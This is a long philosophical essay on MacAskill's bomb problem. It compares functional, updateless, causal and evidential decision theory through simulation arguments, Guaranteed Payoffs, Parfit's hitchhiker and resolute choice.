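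A CDT agent who at first intends to take Right can't switch to Left gradually, because each small step towards Left makes it more likely that the simulated and real readers will choose differently and the real one will burn. Under the simulation argument, she can take Left if she already intended to, but she has no reason to switch to it from Right.

### Is anyone in there?

Bentham's Bulldog rejects the idea that you might be the simulation, because we can stipulate that the simulated algorithm isn't conscious. You are conscious, so you know that you are the real person and that taking Left will kill you.

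Heighn claims that knowing whether you were real or the simulation would influence your decision, so you would no longer share a decision procedure with the simulation. That is true if you act on the knowledge. But you might know that you are conscious and still choose as the simulation does, and the predictor's failure rate implies that you almost certainly will. A simulation that reproduced all your reasoning would presumably also output "I am conscious, so I must be real" and then take the same box as you.

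The stipulation therefore restores MacAskill's claim about full knowledge but does not change FDT's recommendation. FDT requires the simulation to compute the same function as you, which it can do whether or not it feels anything.

A defender could deny that such a simulation is possible. A commenter under MacAskill's post suggests that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent must be conscious. Aaronson gets a similar result by defining "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He imagines someone who recalls an incident at summer camp, counts the letters in a few words from the memory, and takes one box because the total is odd. To predict this choice, the predictor has to reproduce the memory and the counting. Aaronson argues that because you could base your choice on anything in your mind, anyone who can predict the choice can predict everything else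 about you.

One of Aaronson's readers objected that the predictor needs to forecast only which boxes you take, and that a small part of your brain might be enough for that. The same reader added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether you knew and accepted it. Another reader doubted that people, who have limited computing power, can base a decision on any aspect of their experience they like.

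The bomb problem gives some support to each side. People don't normally count letters when deciding whether to burn to death, and someone who would take Right would probably do so whatever she was remembering. A crude model could therefore predict her well. But if a stray thought made her choose the other box more than once in a trillion trillion times, the model would also have to predict those occasions. A predictor this accurate probably needs a very detailed model of her. Decision theory can't settle whether such a model has experiences, which is a question about consciousness.

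### Agents who care only about themselves

Bentham's Bulldog adds a second objection. Decision theory generally assumes that you are self-interested. If you are the simulated algorithm, you care about what happens to the algorithm, but the money and the bomb affect somebody else.

Wei Dai had made a closely related point in his 2019 comment under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He considers the version in which the simulation sees a bomb, and imagines an agent who is "indexically" selfish, meaning that she cares about whoever "I" refers to when she says it. She reasons that if she is the simulation, her choice doesn't matter, because the simulation ends when she chooses. If she is real, Left will burn her, so she should take Right. Dai finds this answer intuitively correct for her, and he says that UDT can't give it.

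The trouble comes from what UDT ranks. Its utility function applies to whole histories of the world, which specify everything that happens to everyone. In the bomb problem, a single history can contain both a simulated reader and a real one. To express the selfish agent's concern, you would need to add a pointer to one of them, labelled "me", and UDT has no place for it. It chooses one response for both readers and compares the histories that result. Dai concludes that UDT "essentially forces an agent to be altruistic to its copies". (He has since added a qualification. A UDT agent may value some copies more than others, as long as the weights are fixed for good and don't change with what she observes.)

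Dai thinks this is a real problem if UDT is meant for humans, since we plausibly have selfish values of this kind. He sees less of a problem for AI systems, because building one with such values doesn't seem to make sense.

Another commenter replied that even a selfish agent would want, before opening her eyes, to bind herself to take Left. If so, taking Right only looks correct because she failed to make a useful commitment. The expected costs support this if the commitment binds both the real and the simulated reader. Before she knows what she will see, she has a one-half chance of being real, so a shared commitment to Right costs her $50 on average, compared with almost nothing for Left. A commitment made by the real agent alone, after the predictor has finished, would not affect the bomb.

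Dai granted the point about commitment but said the agent could reply that she hadn't in fact made a commitment, and that given this and what she cares about, it is rational for her to take Right. He didn't know how to answer her without showing that her values were somehow wrong. The other commenter agreed that taking Right would be rational for her.

The commenter then asked why such an agent couldn't adopt UDT from that moment on, with a utility function that counts only copies who saw the bomb without having committed themselves, and claimed that UDT would then choose Right. This works only if the agent also starts from new probabilities that take her situation as given. Under the original prior, a policy of taking Left still almost never harms a real person who sees a bomb, while a policy of taking Right nearly always costs such a person $100.

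Dai saw nothing wrong with the proposal but thought it would replace the agent's original selfishness with a different and perhaps alien kind. She might want to think about it for much longer first, and she probably couldn't make the change binding without technology for altering her own mind.

FDT differs from CDT in more than how generous the agent's values are. In the prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin, an FDT agent who cares nothing for her twin still cooperates, because the twin will make the same choice and she will get a shorter sentence. This exchange might suggest that FDT is just CDT with more generous values. That description fits the bomb problem fairly well, because the agent who burns gains nothing and the benefit goes to versions of her who never see the bomb.

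### A predictor who analyses your brain

A commenter under *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* proposes testing the simulation argument by changing MacAskill's case so that the predictor, instead of running a simulation, carefully analysed your brain and deduced what you would do. You would then have no particular reason to think there is a second version of you who might be reading the note. As far as the commenter can see, FDT still recommends Left, because if your procedure outputs Left, she will have deduced this and put no bomb in that box.

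The commenter is right about FDT, as long as the analysis works by modelling how you decide and covers what you would do on reading the bomb note. As with Bomb*, the case in the July 2026 post on commitment theory, a full simulation isn't necessary.

You might worry that the predictor secretly ran a simulation as part of her analysis, and that you are the simulated reader. The commenter replies that you would have to be almost certain of this for Left to be the better choice. On the causal calculation above, if you expect the other reader to take Right, you would need to be more than 99.999% sure.

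Cooper and colleagues suggest a way to rescue the argument even where nobody is simulated. Perhaps you should think that you might be the prediction itself, on the grounds that whether something counts as you depends only on how it behaves. They show that CDT can then be reconciled with the policy you would choose in advance, as long as the prediction varies smoothly with your policy. A predictor who analyses your brain could easily break that condition. She might calculate that you have a 60% chance of taking Left and predict Left whenever the chance is over 50%, so that her prediction switches abruptly at 50%. The suggestion is also hard to believe in the bomb problem. Someone holding a note that she knows to be true would have to doubt that she will burn, on the grounds that she might herself be the prediction the dead predictor made.

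FDT and UDT don't depend on the idea that you could be in a simulation. Another reader of Heighn's post asked whether FDT does, and a commenter answered that it doesn't. The commenter treats cases where you might be in a temporary simulation as a separate kind of problem, and doubts that MacAskill meant the bomb problem to be one of them.

Heighn also describes the real person and the simulation by saying that "you are both of them, at different times", rather than that you can't tell which one you are. *Another attempt to explain UDT* similarly says, "You're all your copies at once." It applies this to counterfactual mugging, where your decision affects both the heads world and the tails world, and learning which one you are in changes nothing. This is the ordinary UDT calculation, which doesn't require you to be unsure how the coin landed.

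The same is true of UDT's expected costs in the bomb problem, which depend on how the predictor's decision varies with yours and not on the chance that you are the simulation. The simulation is a vivid way to picture that dependence, but FDT's case for Left doesn't need it. Heighn's reply to MacAskill does rely on the chance that you are the simulation. If the predictor analysed your brain instead, or if her simulation felt nothing, you know that you are the one who will burn, and FDT still tells you to take Left.

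## Is it irrational to take an option you know to be worse?

MacAskill thinks that no acceptable decision theory could give this advice. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he proposes that an agent who is certain of the state of nature and of the utility of each action "should choose the action that maximises utility". He calls this principle Guaranteed Payoffs. In the bomb problem, the state of nature is whether there is a bomb in Left. MacAskill doesn't argue for the principle at length. He says that you don't need expected utility theory to work out what to do when nothing is uncertain, and that the principle should be one of the most basic constraints on any decision theory.

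His argument against FDT is then short:

1. An agent who is certain of the state of nature and of every payoff should take the option with the highest utility.
2. In the bomb problem, you are certain that Left will kill you and that Right will cost you $100, so you should take Right.
3. FDT tells you to take Left, so FDT is wrong.

CDT and EDT always obey the principle, because the expected utility of an option with only one possible outcome is the utility of that outcome. FDT can break the principle because it also gives weight to outcomes you have already ruled out.

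One commenter under MacAskill's post objects that Guaranteed Payoffs assumes that CDT is correct under certainty. But EDT satisfies the principle too. An evidential decision theorist can accept it and still disagree with CDT by taking one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where the agent can't see into box B and the principle doesn't apply.

### The same idea in academic philosophy

Academic philosophers have tended to treat this sort of principle as too obvious to need defending. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells (2017) spend one sentence on it, saying that decision theory is easy when an agent knows the "actual value" of each option, because an option is then permissible if and only if it has the highest actual value. In a footnote, they compare this with the philosopher Frank Ramsey's 1926 remark that a person with no doubts about anything would always choose whatever he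 thought would lead to "the greatest sum of good".

MacAskill's principle applies only if you are certain, while Spencer and Wells's applies if you know. Most people would say you can know where your car is parked without giving that a probability of 1. So Spencer and Wells's principle may avoid the objection that a good Bayesian is never certain about the world.

They also explain what makes one option better than another. The actual value of an option is the value of the outcome that would result if you chose it, and to work this out you imagine choosing differently while leaving the past as it was. In their example, an extortionist in a car park tells a moviegoer that he will smash her windshield unless she pays him $10. She has every reason to believe him, and a new windshield costs $1,000. She should obviously pay, because paying keeps the windshield intact. The actual values are −$10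 for paying and −$1,000 for refusing. If you instead held the state of the windshield fixed, she would be $10 better off not paying, whether it was broken or not.

A defender of FDT could say that the bomb is like the windshield, because whether it is there depends on what your decision procedure outputs. Spencer and Wells's definition rules this out. The predictor planted the bomb long ago, so if you hold the past fixed, the bomb stays in Left and the actual value of taking Left is death. Their principle therefore agrees with MacAskill's, but a functional decision theorist would dispute what "would result" means before considering the principle itself.

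You can accept the principle without being a causal decision theorist. Spencer and Wells accept it but reject CDT, partly because of a case called the Frustrater. You can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has divided $100 between the boxes. If she expected you to take one of them, she put all the money in the other, and if she expected you to take the envelope, she put $50 in each. The boxes' causal expected values add up to $100, so at least one must be worth $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope. But people who take a box nearly always find it empty, and Spencer and Wells think you should take the $40. If the boxes were glass and you could see $100 in box A, the principle would imply that you should take box A.

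MacAskill's principle has a similar name to the Guaranteed Principle, which Spencer (2021) uses against CDT in *An argument against causal decision theory*. Spencer argues that rational agents' preferences satisfy this principle and that CDT agents' preferences don't. His argument involves a sequence of choices. MacAskill's principle is about a single choice under certainty, where CDT always complies, so the two arguments don't conflict.

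### Demski's reply

Demski thinks MacAskill is using the wrong test. In his comments under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he says we should judge a decision by its expected utility under the prior that defines the problem. Left is the better choice by that test, as we calculated earlier, so CDT and EDT fail it.

He thinks FDT could accept a version of Guaranteed Payoffs about prior uncertainty, on which an agent should take the best option if nothing was uncertain to begin with. But that version doesn't apply to the bomb problem, because the problem's description includes the predictor's failure rate. You could remove the uncertainty by making the predictor perfect, but then an agent who takes Left could never find the bomb.

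Demski compares someone who objects to taking Left after finding the bomb to a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and complains that the bet now looks irrational. The LessWrong user Vaniver makes a similar comparison with people who boarded a plane that crashed. We don't call them morons for boarding, because we judge them by what they knew at the time.

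Critics of FDT can agree with all of this. A good bet is still a good bet if you lose it, and the passengers made no mistake. But a gambler who has lost and passengers on a falling plane have no decision left to make. The reader of the note still does, so she is more like a passenger at the gate who has just learned that this plane will crash. Nobody thinks that passenger should board because most planes land safely. The comparison with gambling would work only if the gambler had lost, hadn't yet paid, and could walk away without consequences. Vaniver offers an example like this, which we'll come to shortly.

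Demski also proposes that people shouldn't state a decision problem unless they have in mind "a well-specified way to predictably put agents into that scenario". He calls this the construction and thinks we should judge agents by how well they do when we put them through it.

In MacAskill's scenario, nearly all agents who take Left are unharmed and pay nothing. Suppose instead that a madman puts a bomb in Left for everybody and leaves the same note. Every agent who took Left would then die, so FDT would recommend Right. Demski complains that MacAskill describes the first scenario but judges the agents as though they were in something like the second.

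The rule is useful because it requires an author to say what the predictor did, and much depends on that. But it doesn't imply that an agent must choose as though she were still at the start of the construction. A critic can specify the whole process in as much detail as Demski wants and then ask what is rational for the one agent who finds the bomb.

### The sandwich

In MacAskill's sandwich example, you expected to prefer avocado but have found that you prefer hummus. Demski answers that the best policy is to order whichever you turn out to prefer. We can check this with numbers. Suppose you initially thought there was a 70% chance that you prefer avocado, and that the sandwich you prefer is worth $10 to you and the other one $6.

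| Policy | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|
| Always order avocado | $8.80 |
| Always order hummus | $7.20 |
| Order whichever you turn out to prefer | $10 |
| Order whichever you turn out not to prefer | $6 |

The third policy is best under the prior, and following it means ordering hummus. MacAskill's example would work only against an agent who had to order the same sandwich whatever she learned.

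We can also see from this when an updateless agent will act differently from everyone else. Write π for a policy, x for an observation and π(x) for what the policy tells you to do after observing x. The value of the policy by the prior is

V(π) = Σₓ P(x | π) · U(π(x), x).

In the sandwich case, your policy has no effect on which sandwich you prefer, so P(x | π) is the same for every policy. You can then pick the best act for each observation separately, as an agent who updates on her evidence does. In the bomb problem, P(x | π) depends on the policy. The probability of finding the bomb note is almost 1 if you would take Right on reading it, and 10⁻²⁴ if you would take Left.

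The two approaches would also conflict over lunch if we added a predictor. Suppose she has already given $100 to everyone she expected to order avocado even if they preferred hummus. You have the $100 and you prefer hummus. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, you should order hummus because the money is already yours, but under UDT, you should order avocado because getting $100 outweighs losing $4 of enjoyment 30% of the time.

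MacAskill also found it striking that the 2017 paper on FDT never mentions the prior as a standard. Demski explains that the paper focused on cases of uncertainty about logic and mathematics, where it is unclear what the prior should be.

### A game with one player

The prior standard is easier to picture if we set the bomb problem out as a game for one player:

1. The player, in the role of the simulated reader, sees the bomb note and chooses a box.
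2. Chance decides whether the prediction matches that choice. It fails to match with probability 10⁻²⁴.
3. The predictor plants the bomb or leaves Left empty, and writes a true note.
4. The player, now in the role of the real reader, sees the note and chooses a box.

UDT picks the strategy with the best average result for the whole game. CDT's advice must also be optimal in every subgame. If we start at step 4 with a bomb in Left, the best move is Right, so a strategy of taking Left doesn't meet this requirement.

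Game theorists mainly use the test to rule out threats that nobody would carry out. A commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives the example of nuclear deterrence. Once the enemy's missiles are in the air, firing back saves nobody, so a country that always does what is best from then on won't retaliate. An enemy who knows this has less reason to hold back. The commenter concludes that we already reject Guaranteed Payoffs in practice. A defender of the principle could answer that retaliating after deterrence has failed would be pointless slaughter, even if it was useful for the enemy to expect it.

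Demski's description has a technical difficulty. In standard game theory, a subgame can begin only at a point where the player knows exactly where she is. If a reader can't tell whether she is simulated or real, step 4 isn't such a point, and the usual test doesn't exclude Left. The test applies if the real reader knows that she is real, but then nothing in an ordinary game forces the two readers to choose alike, so you have to add the predictor's accuracy as a further rule.

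Demski also considers the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which you list the possible states of the world and what each act would lead to in each one. If you list only the state in which there is a bomb, the predictor is irrelevant and Right is better. If you list both the state in which she predicts correctly and the state in which she fails, a policy of taking Left is better. Savage's framework has no rule for which list to use after you have read the note.

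### Parfit's hitchhiker

Several commenters think other puzzles refute Guaranteed Payoffs. Their main example is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue you from the desert only if he expects you to pay him in town. Suppose the fare is $1,000 and the driver is wrong about people 1% of the time. As before, dying is as bad for you as losing $10 million.

If you would pay, he nearly always rescues you, and your expected cost is

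99% × $1,000 + 1% × $10,000,000 = $100,990.

If you would refuse to pay, the driver nearly always leaves you to die, and your expected cost is $9.9 million. But once you are in town, you are certain to be $1,000 better off if you don't pay, so Guaranteed Payoffs, CDT and EDT all recommend refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the puzzle as one where FDT gets more utility than CDT and EDT, and Armstrong concludes from it that Guaranteed Payoffs isn't a very sound principle.

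A defender of Guaranteed Payoffs can say that we feel we should pay because of things the puzzle leaves out. The driver saved your life and you owe him the money. You may also have promised to pay, and you might be ashamed of yourself if you didn't. If you care about any of this, paying could have the higher utility, and Guaranteed Payoffs would then require you to pay. To test the principle, we have to imagine someone who cares only about money and her own survival. It is less obvious that she would be irrational to walk away. The defender can add that she should have bound herself to pay while still in the desert, if she could.

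### Cutting off your leg

Bentham's Bulldog gives a case with no driver. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9% accuracy simulates you to find out whether, thirty years after waking up, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. She wakes you if she expects you to do it and otherwise leaves you asleep. You have now been awake for thirty years. Should you cut off your leg?

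Suppose that waking up is worth $10 million to you and that losing a leg is as bad as losing $1 million. People who would cut off their leg get an average of

99.9% × ($10,000,000 − $1,000,000) = $8,991,000,

while people who wouldn't get only $10,000, because the predictor nearly always leaves them asleep. FDT therefore tells you to cut off your leg. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is crazy, since the probability that you are awake is already 100%.

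This case is a better test of Guaranteed Payoffs than the hitchhiker case. You might pay the driver out of gratitude or honesty, but neither gives you a reason to saw off your leg, because you made no promise, you owe nobody anything, and nobody gains from your loss.

Defenders of FDT often reply to the bomb problem that their agents almost never find a bomb. That reply is also unavailable in the leg case. Of a thousand people who would cut off their leg, about 999 wake up, and every one of them has to cut it off. But they have had thirty years of life that they would almost certainly not have had if they were the kind of person who refuses. A reader who takes Left and finds the bomb has had no such benefit.

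### Transparent boxes and a coin

Guaranteed Payoffs implies that you should take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Critics of FDT already think that is the right answer, so only someone already convinced that you should leave the $1,000 behind will see the case as a counterexample to the principle.

Vaniver, who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* and worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper, gives the example of a bet. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin toss at two to one in your favour. If you win, you can demand your winnings or let her off, and if you lose, you can pay or back out. She will pay you only if she predicts that you would have paid her after losing. What you do affects nothing else in your life.

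Let your stake be $100 and hers $200. If you are someone who pays, you win $200 half the time and lose $100 half the time:

½ × $200 − ½ × $100 = $50.

If you would back out after losing, she won't pay you when you win, so on average you get nothing. Suppose you call heads and the coin comes up tails. Guaranteed Payoffs implies that you should keep your $100, while FDT implies that you should hand it over. Vaniver objects that Guaranteed Payoffs stops you from cooperating with yourself across the coin's possible outcomes.

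The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If she is right about you with probability p, paying is worth 100p − 50 dollars on average, and backing out is worth 100(1 − p), because she sometimes pays people who would have backed out. Paying is the better policy if

100p − 50 > 100(1 − p)

p > 0.75.

This case has what the earlier comparison lacked, a gambler who has lost a good bet and can still decide whether to pay. Many people will feel that he should. A defender of Guaranteed Payoffs can again attribute this to honesty, because the gambler agreed to the bet and would break his word by refusing. If the predictor had only announced after the toss that the gambler owed her $100, the case would be very close to counterfactual mugging, where far fewer people feel any duty to pay.

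The defender can also point out that Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't stop you from taking good bets. Before the toss, you don't know how the coin will land, so the principle doesn't apply. If a third party offered to hold your $100 and hand it over if you lost, you should accept and be willing to pay up to $50 for the service. But an FDT agent gets the $50 average without paying anyone to hold her money.

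Another commenter gives an example without a predictor. Suppose the police ask whether you committed a crime. You didn't, so you are better off saying so than refusing to answer. But if you refuse to answer only when you are guilty, your silence will reveal your guilt. Someone who hates lying, and doesn't want the police to be able to tell whether she is guilty, might therefore refuse to answer even when she is innocent. A defender of Guaranteed Payoffs can accept this if the police are likely to question her again, because her silence today protects her later. If no one will ever ask her again, the defender will say that she should tell them she is innocent.

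These cases differ in whether your policy has done you any good by the time you have to follow it.

| Case | What following FDT costs you now | Has your policy already benefited you? |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | $1,000 | Yes, the driver rescued you |
| Transparent Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | Yes, box B is full |
| Leg | A leg | Yes, you woke up |
| Coin bet, after losing | $100 | No |
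| Bomb | Your life, though you save $100 | No |

Someone could think that you should pay for benefits you have received but not for benefits you would have received if things had gone differently. She would pay the driver and take Right in the bomb problem. But she couldn't use Guaranteed Payoffs to argue for Right, because she breaks that principle whenever she pays a driver for purely selfish reasons.

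### Heighn and Said Achmiz

Said Achmiz came closest to this position, arguing with Heighn in the comments under Heighn's 2021 reply to MacAskill, *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*. Achmiz thought the choice was between burning to death and paying $100, and that no argument could make burning to death the right answer. Heighn asked whether he would pay in Parfit's hitchhiker. Achmiz said he would, because the driver had saved his life and was asking for far less in return, whereas the agent who takes the bomb gets nothing.

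Heighn thought this was inconsistent. In both puzzles you accept a loss when refusing would no longer harm you. Achmiz's distinction is real, but it means he needs more than Guaranteed Payoffs to explain his answers, unless he would pay the driver out of fairness.

Heighn's main argument was that agents who take Left almost never meet the bomb. Achmiz replied that the agent in the story has met it. He thought taking Left would be perfectly reasonable if the boxes were closed and you chose without knowing what was in them, since people take bigger risks whenever they cross the road. But the boxes are open, so taking Left isn't a gamble.

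Heighn answered that the story also includes an extremely accurate predictor, and he thought Achmiz was considering the bomb but ignoring the predictor. Another commenter went further and said that taking Left makes it true that the bomb was never there.

Achmiz tested the claim that "if you take Left, there is no bomb" with a thought experiment. Suppose you were about to take Right, as the predictor foresaw, but a cosmic ray hits your brain and makes you take Left. You would burn, because the bomb is already in Left. This doesn't refute FDT, which makes recommendations about the output of your decision procedure, not about accidents. But it does show that the claim is false as a description of what taking Left would do to the box in front of you.

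Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, tried to explain why the two sides kept misunderstanding each other. Most readers assume that the situation in a thought experiment is really happening. A supporter of UDT treats it as an input to a decision procedure, and you can ask what the procedure would output for an input it never receives, just as you can ask what you would do if the sky turned green. On this view, MacAskill's story may describe a scene that exists only in the predictor's model of you. This explains how a question about the bomb can matter to someone who will never see one. But it doesn't fully answer Achmiz, because the predictor's failure rate isn't zero, and MacAskill is asking about an agent who really faces the bomb.

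Achmiz suggested combining the two answers by following FDT except when it would have you burn to death. Another commenter pointed out that a predictor who predicts what you would do after reading the bomb note will foresee the exception. She will plant the bomb, and you will pay $100. If she instead predicts what you would do without the note, Achmiz's suggestion is the best policy, and FDT already recommends it.

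Late in the argument, Achmiz asked why he should put a finite value on his life. If he valued it infinitely, Right would be the correct choice under FDT too. But he had already said that Left would be a reasonable gamble if the boxes were closed, and someone who valued his own life infinitely couldn't accept even that tiny risk to save $100. His objection is therefore stronger without the infinite value.

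They ended up agreeing on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Heighn granted that Right gives you more utility in the situation MacAskill describes, but thought we should be choosing a strategy. Achmiz granted that Left is a sensible gamble for someone who can't see the bomb. He also said one could reasonably call the bomb problem a rare failure of FDT and still prefer FDT overall, but he objected to calling the agent's death the correct choice.

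### Outcomes that didn't happen

The two sides disagree about whether an agent should give any weight to outcomes that she knows didn't happen. If she should, the reader of the bomb note can count all the cases in which she would have found an empty box, and these outweigh her own death. Otherwise, she should compare only dying with paying $100.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) covers this disagreement without taking a side. It suggests treating each theory as a way of calculating the expected utility of following a decision rule. Some theories condition that calculation on what the agent currently observes, and others don't. FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares first defined it, leaves out the observation and also uses a different notion of causality. The paper describes a hypothetical agent in the transparent Newcomb's problem who never committed to anything,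 realises that she would have liked to commit to leaving the $1,000 behind, and acts as though she had.

We can't use Guaranteed Payoffs to show that this agent is wrong, or Demski's standard to show that she is right, because each depends on an answer to the question in dispute, which is whether outcomes she has ruled out still matter. Guaranteed Payoffs counts only the outcomes still open to her, while Demski's standard counts the others too. When functional decision theorists say that their agents get the most utility, their total also includes cases the agent has ruled out.

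Bentham's Bulldog says that FDT's agent sets herself on fire "for no benefit". He reports that some defenders of FDT object that the benefit comes from having a decision procedure that would do this. He answers that when you choose, you already know that taking Left will do no good. In the story as MacAskill tells it, he is right that nobody gets the benefit, because the reader who finds an empty box and saves $100 doesn't exist. If such readers did exist, and you could save a vast number of them $100 each by burning to death, you would face a different problem, about how much to sacrifice for others.

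MacAskill also objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that if an agent may count worlds she isn't in, her results will depend on which worlds we include, and CDT and EDT could also do best if we chose the right ones. Demski answers that the construction of the problem determines which to include. Vaniver similarly says that we should judge an FDT agent from the "natural" starting point, not any point we like. But MacAskill's story could start before the predictor ran her simulation or just after she planted the bomb. In the second case, the probability of a bomb is already 1 and the best policy is to take Right. Starting earlier seems natural because the story describes how the predictor made her decision, but that doesn't show that the agent is irrational if she starts from where she is.

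Vaniver accepts that defenders of FDT still need to justify considering everything connected with your decision, rather than only what your act will cause. Vaniver says that the case for this "hasn't been as compelling as I'd like it to be".

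## Can the best policy require an irrational act?

Perhaps both sides are right. It may be best to be someone who would take Left, since such people almost never find a bomb, but irrational to take Left once the bomb is there. Causal decision theorists say much the same about Newcomb's problem. If a predictor pays people for being irrational, irrational people will be rich, but this doesn't make them any more rational.

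### Judging acts and agents separately

MacAskill develops this idea near the end of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He separates a criterion of rightness, the standard for whether a choice is right, from a decision procedure, the method you use to choose. In chess you win by checkmating your opponent, but you'll play better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing your queen out too early, than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, an act utilitarian thinks the right act is whichever produces the most wellbeing, but she may do more good by almost never lying than by working out the effects of each lie.

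MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares conflate criteria for judging acts with procedures for making decisions. He quotes them praising FDT for how well its followers do, for how much an agent would get on average if she faced the same dilemma repeatedly, and for results in worlds the agent isn't in. Most often they seem to be asking which theory would get an agent the most utility over her lifetime if she used it. That question is about procedures, while CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts, so he finds it odd to compare FDT with them as a rival.

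MacAskill proposes global causal decision theory, which applies CDT to anything you can evaluate, including acts, rules, characters and dispositions. In a prisoner's dilemma, the right act is to defect, but it may be right to be the sort of person who cooperates, for example if other people can tell what you are like and treat you accordingly. Some philosophers call this "rational irrationality". MacAskill dislikes the phrase because no single thing is both rational and irrational. The irrational act comes from a disposition that is rational to have.

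He doesn't apply global CDT to the bomb problem. Global CDT judges acts and dispositions only by their effects, and the predictor died long ago. If you became disposed to take Left after she made her prediction, your disposition had no effect on what she put in the box. In that case, global CDT doesn't support the obvious conclusion that taking Left is the wrong act but being disposed to take it is right because it saves you $100.

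Suppose you get one chance to commit irrevocably to a response to the bomb note, and the predictor took into account how you would use that chance. The table shows which response each theory recommends committing to.

| When you can bind yourself | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | Left | Left | Left |
| After the prediction, before you read the note | Right | Left | Left |
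| After you read the bomb note | Right | Right | Left |

In the middle row, a CDT agent has some probability p of finding a bomb, which she cannot change. Binding herself to Left has an expected cost of p × $10 million, which is 100,000 times the expected cost of binding herself to Right, p × $100, whatever p is. An EDT agent treats binding herself to Left as very strong evidence that the predictor foresaw it and left the box empty.

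MacAskill doesn't say whether the predictor made her prediction before you were old enough to have a view on such choices. If she did, global CDT opposes both taking Left and the disposition to take it, so FDT's defenders gain nothing from the compromise. A global version of EDT would still favour the disposition, since having it is good news however long ago the predictor died.

### Would each theory choose itself?

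Demski doesn't think separating acts from procedures rebuts the case for FDT. In his comments on MacAskill's draft, he argues that CDT and EDT agents who could choose a theory for later problems would often choose FDT over their own, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. He thinks the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should take the best acts.

Philosophers had discussed a similar test before FDT existed. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) takes up Brian Skyrms's 1982 question of whether a decision rule recommends itself. A complete plan specifies what an agent would do in every possible decision problem. A rule is self-recommending if the plan its followers carry out is among the plans that the rule ranks highest. Meacham sets aside agents who expect to forget things, change their values or give in to temptation, since any rule might recommend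 that they not rely on their later selves.

EDT still fails the test in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Before an EDT agent sees the boxes, she prefers a plan of leaving the $1,000 behind to a plan of taking it, but once she sees them, she takes it. Meacham doesn't discuss the bomb problem, which appeared nine years later, but it gives the same result. Before reading the note, an EDT agent thinks it best to take Left even if the note reports a bomb there, but after reading that report, she takes Right.

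For CDT, Meacham uses Satan's Apple, a case from a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she has to leave the Garden of Eden, which lowers her utility by 10 units. Each piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, so a CDT agent accepts them all and ends up with −9. If she had stopped after 100 pieces, she would have almost 1.

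So CDT agents sometimes have reason to want a different rule, but the table shows that it wouldn't be exactly FDT. A CDT agent who chooses her rule after the predictor has died will choose to take Right. She would want a theory that matches FDT for predictions made after she adopts it, and CDT for earlier ones.

It also isn't clear how much it counts in a theory's favor that it recommends itself. Suppose you follow the rule of always taking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. If you had to choose between alphabetical, causal, evidential and functional decision theory, you would choose alphabetical, and in the bomb problem you would take Left. The rule is silly even though it recommends itself, although a theory may still have something wrong with it if it recommends a different one.

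FDT doesn't always endorse itself either. MacAskill imagines a world in which people burn FDT agents at the stake. An FDT agent on her way to that world should adopt another theory if she can. More generally, he argues that the best procedure depends on what the world is like. He would hope that his daughter followed EDT if she might have a gene that causes cancer, but CDT if he already knew whether she had the gene and she didn't know. He adds that the best procedure for a human being wouldn't look like any of these theories, because nobody has time to do the calculations. He is glad that he follows rough rules of thumb himself.

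Demski suggests avoiding this problem by evaluating something narrower than a whole procedure, such as an algorithm's output when it receives the inputs of the bomb problem. How the agent makes everyday decisions then doesn't matter. He claims that Left is the best output even under global CDT, insofar as changing the algorithm's output also changes what the predictor's simulation does. A causal decision theorist will reply that nothing you do today can change a simulation that ended years ago. We get a different simulation only by supposing that the algorithm had a different output wherever it ran, which is how FDT evaluates options.

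### Binding, resolve and rational irrationality

Philosophers were arguing about useful but irrational dispositions long before anyone wrote about the bomb problem, so we can only infer what their views imply about the two boxes.

Derek Parfit thought that it could be rational to make yourself irrational. In one of his examples, an armed robber threatens to kill your children unless you open your safe, and you have a drug that will make you irrational for a while. You should take it, because his threats will then no longer work on you. What you do under its influence is still irrational. By the same reasoning, it can be rational in the bomb problem to become someone who would take Left, even though taking Left is irrational.

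David Gauthier disagreed, arguing in *Morals by Agreement* that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. On his view, if you were right to become someone who takes Left, you are right to take it. Schwarz complains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares never mention Gauthier's book, although their theory closely resembles the one in it.

Gauthier later narrowed his position, holding that you should carry out a plan only if you can expect to do better by carrying it out than if you had never adopted it. The hitchhiker who pays her driver passes this test, because without her plan to pay she would have died in the desert. The reader who takes Left and burns fails it, because without that plan she would have lost only $100. Said Achmiz gave the same two answers in his argument with Heighn, and a principle like Gauthier's would have let him defend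 both.

Edward McClennen defended what he called resolute choice. A resolute agent makes a plan and sticks to it, even if she would choose differently if she were starting afresh. So if you resolved before the prediction to take Left, you now take Left, but this reasoning doesn't apply if you never made a plan.

According to Bermúdez (2010), resolute choice seems compelling from one perspective but can guide action only from a different one. The bomb problem is a good example, because the advantages of being resolute are easy to see before the predictor makes her prediction, but the agent has to be resolute only later, when facing the bomb.

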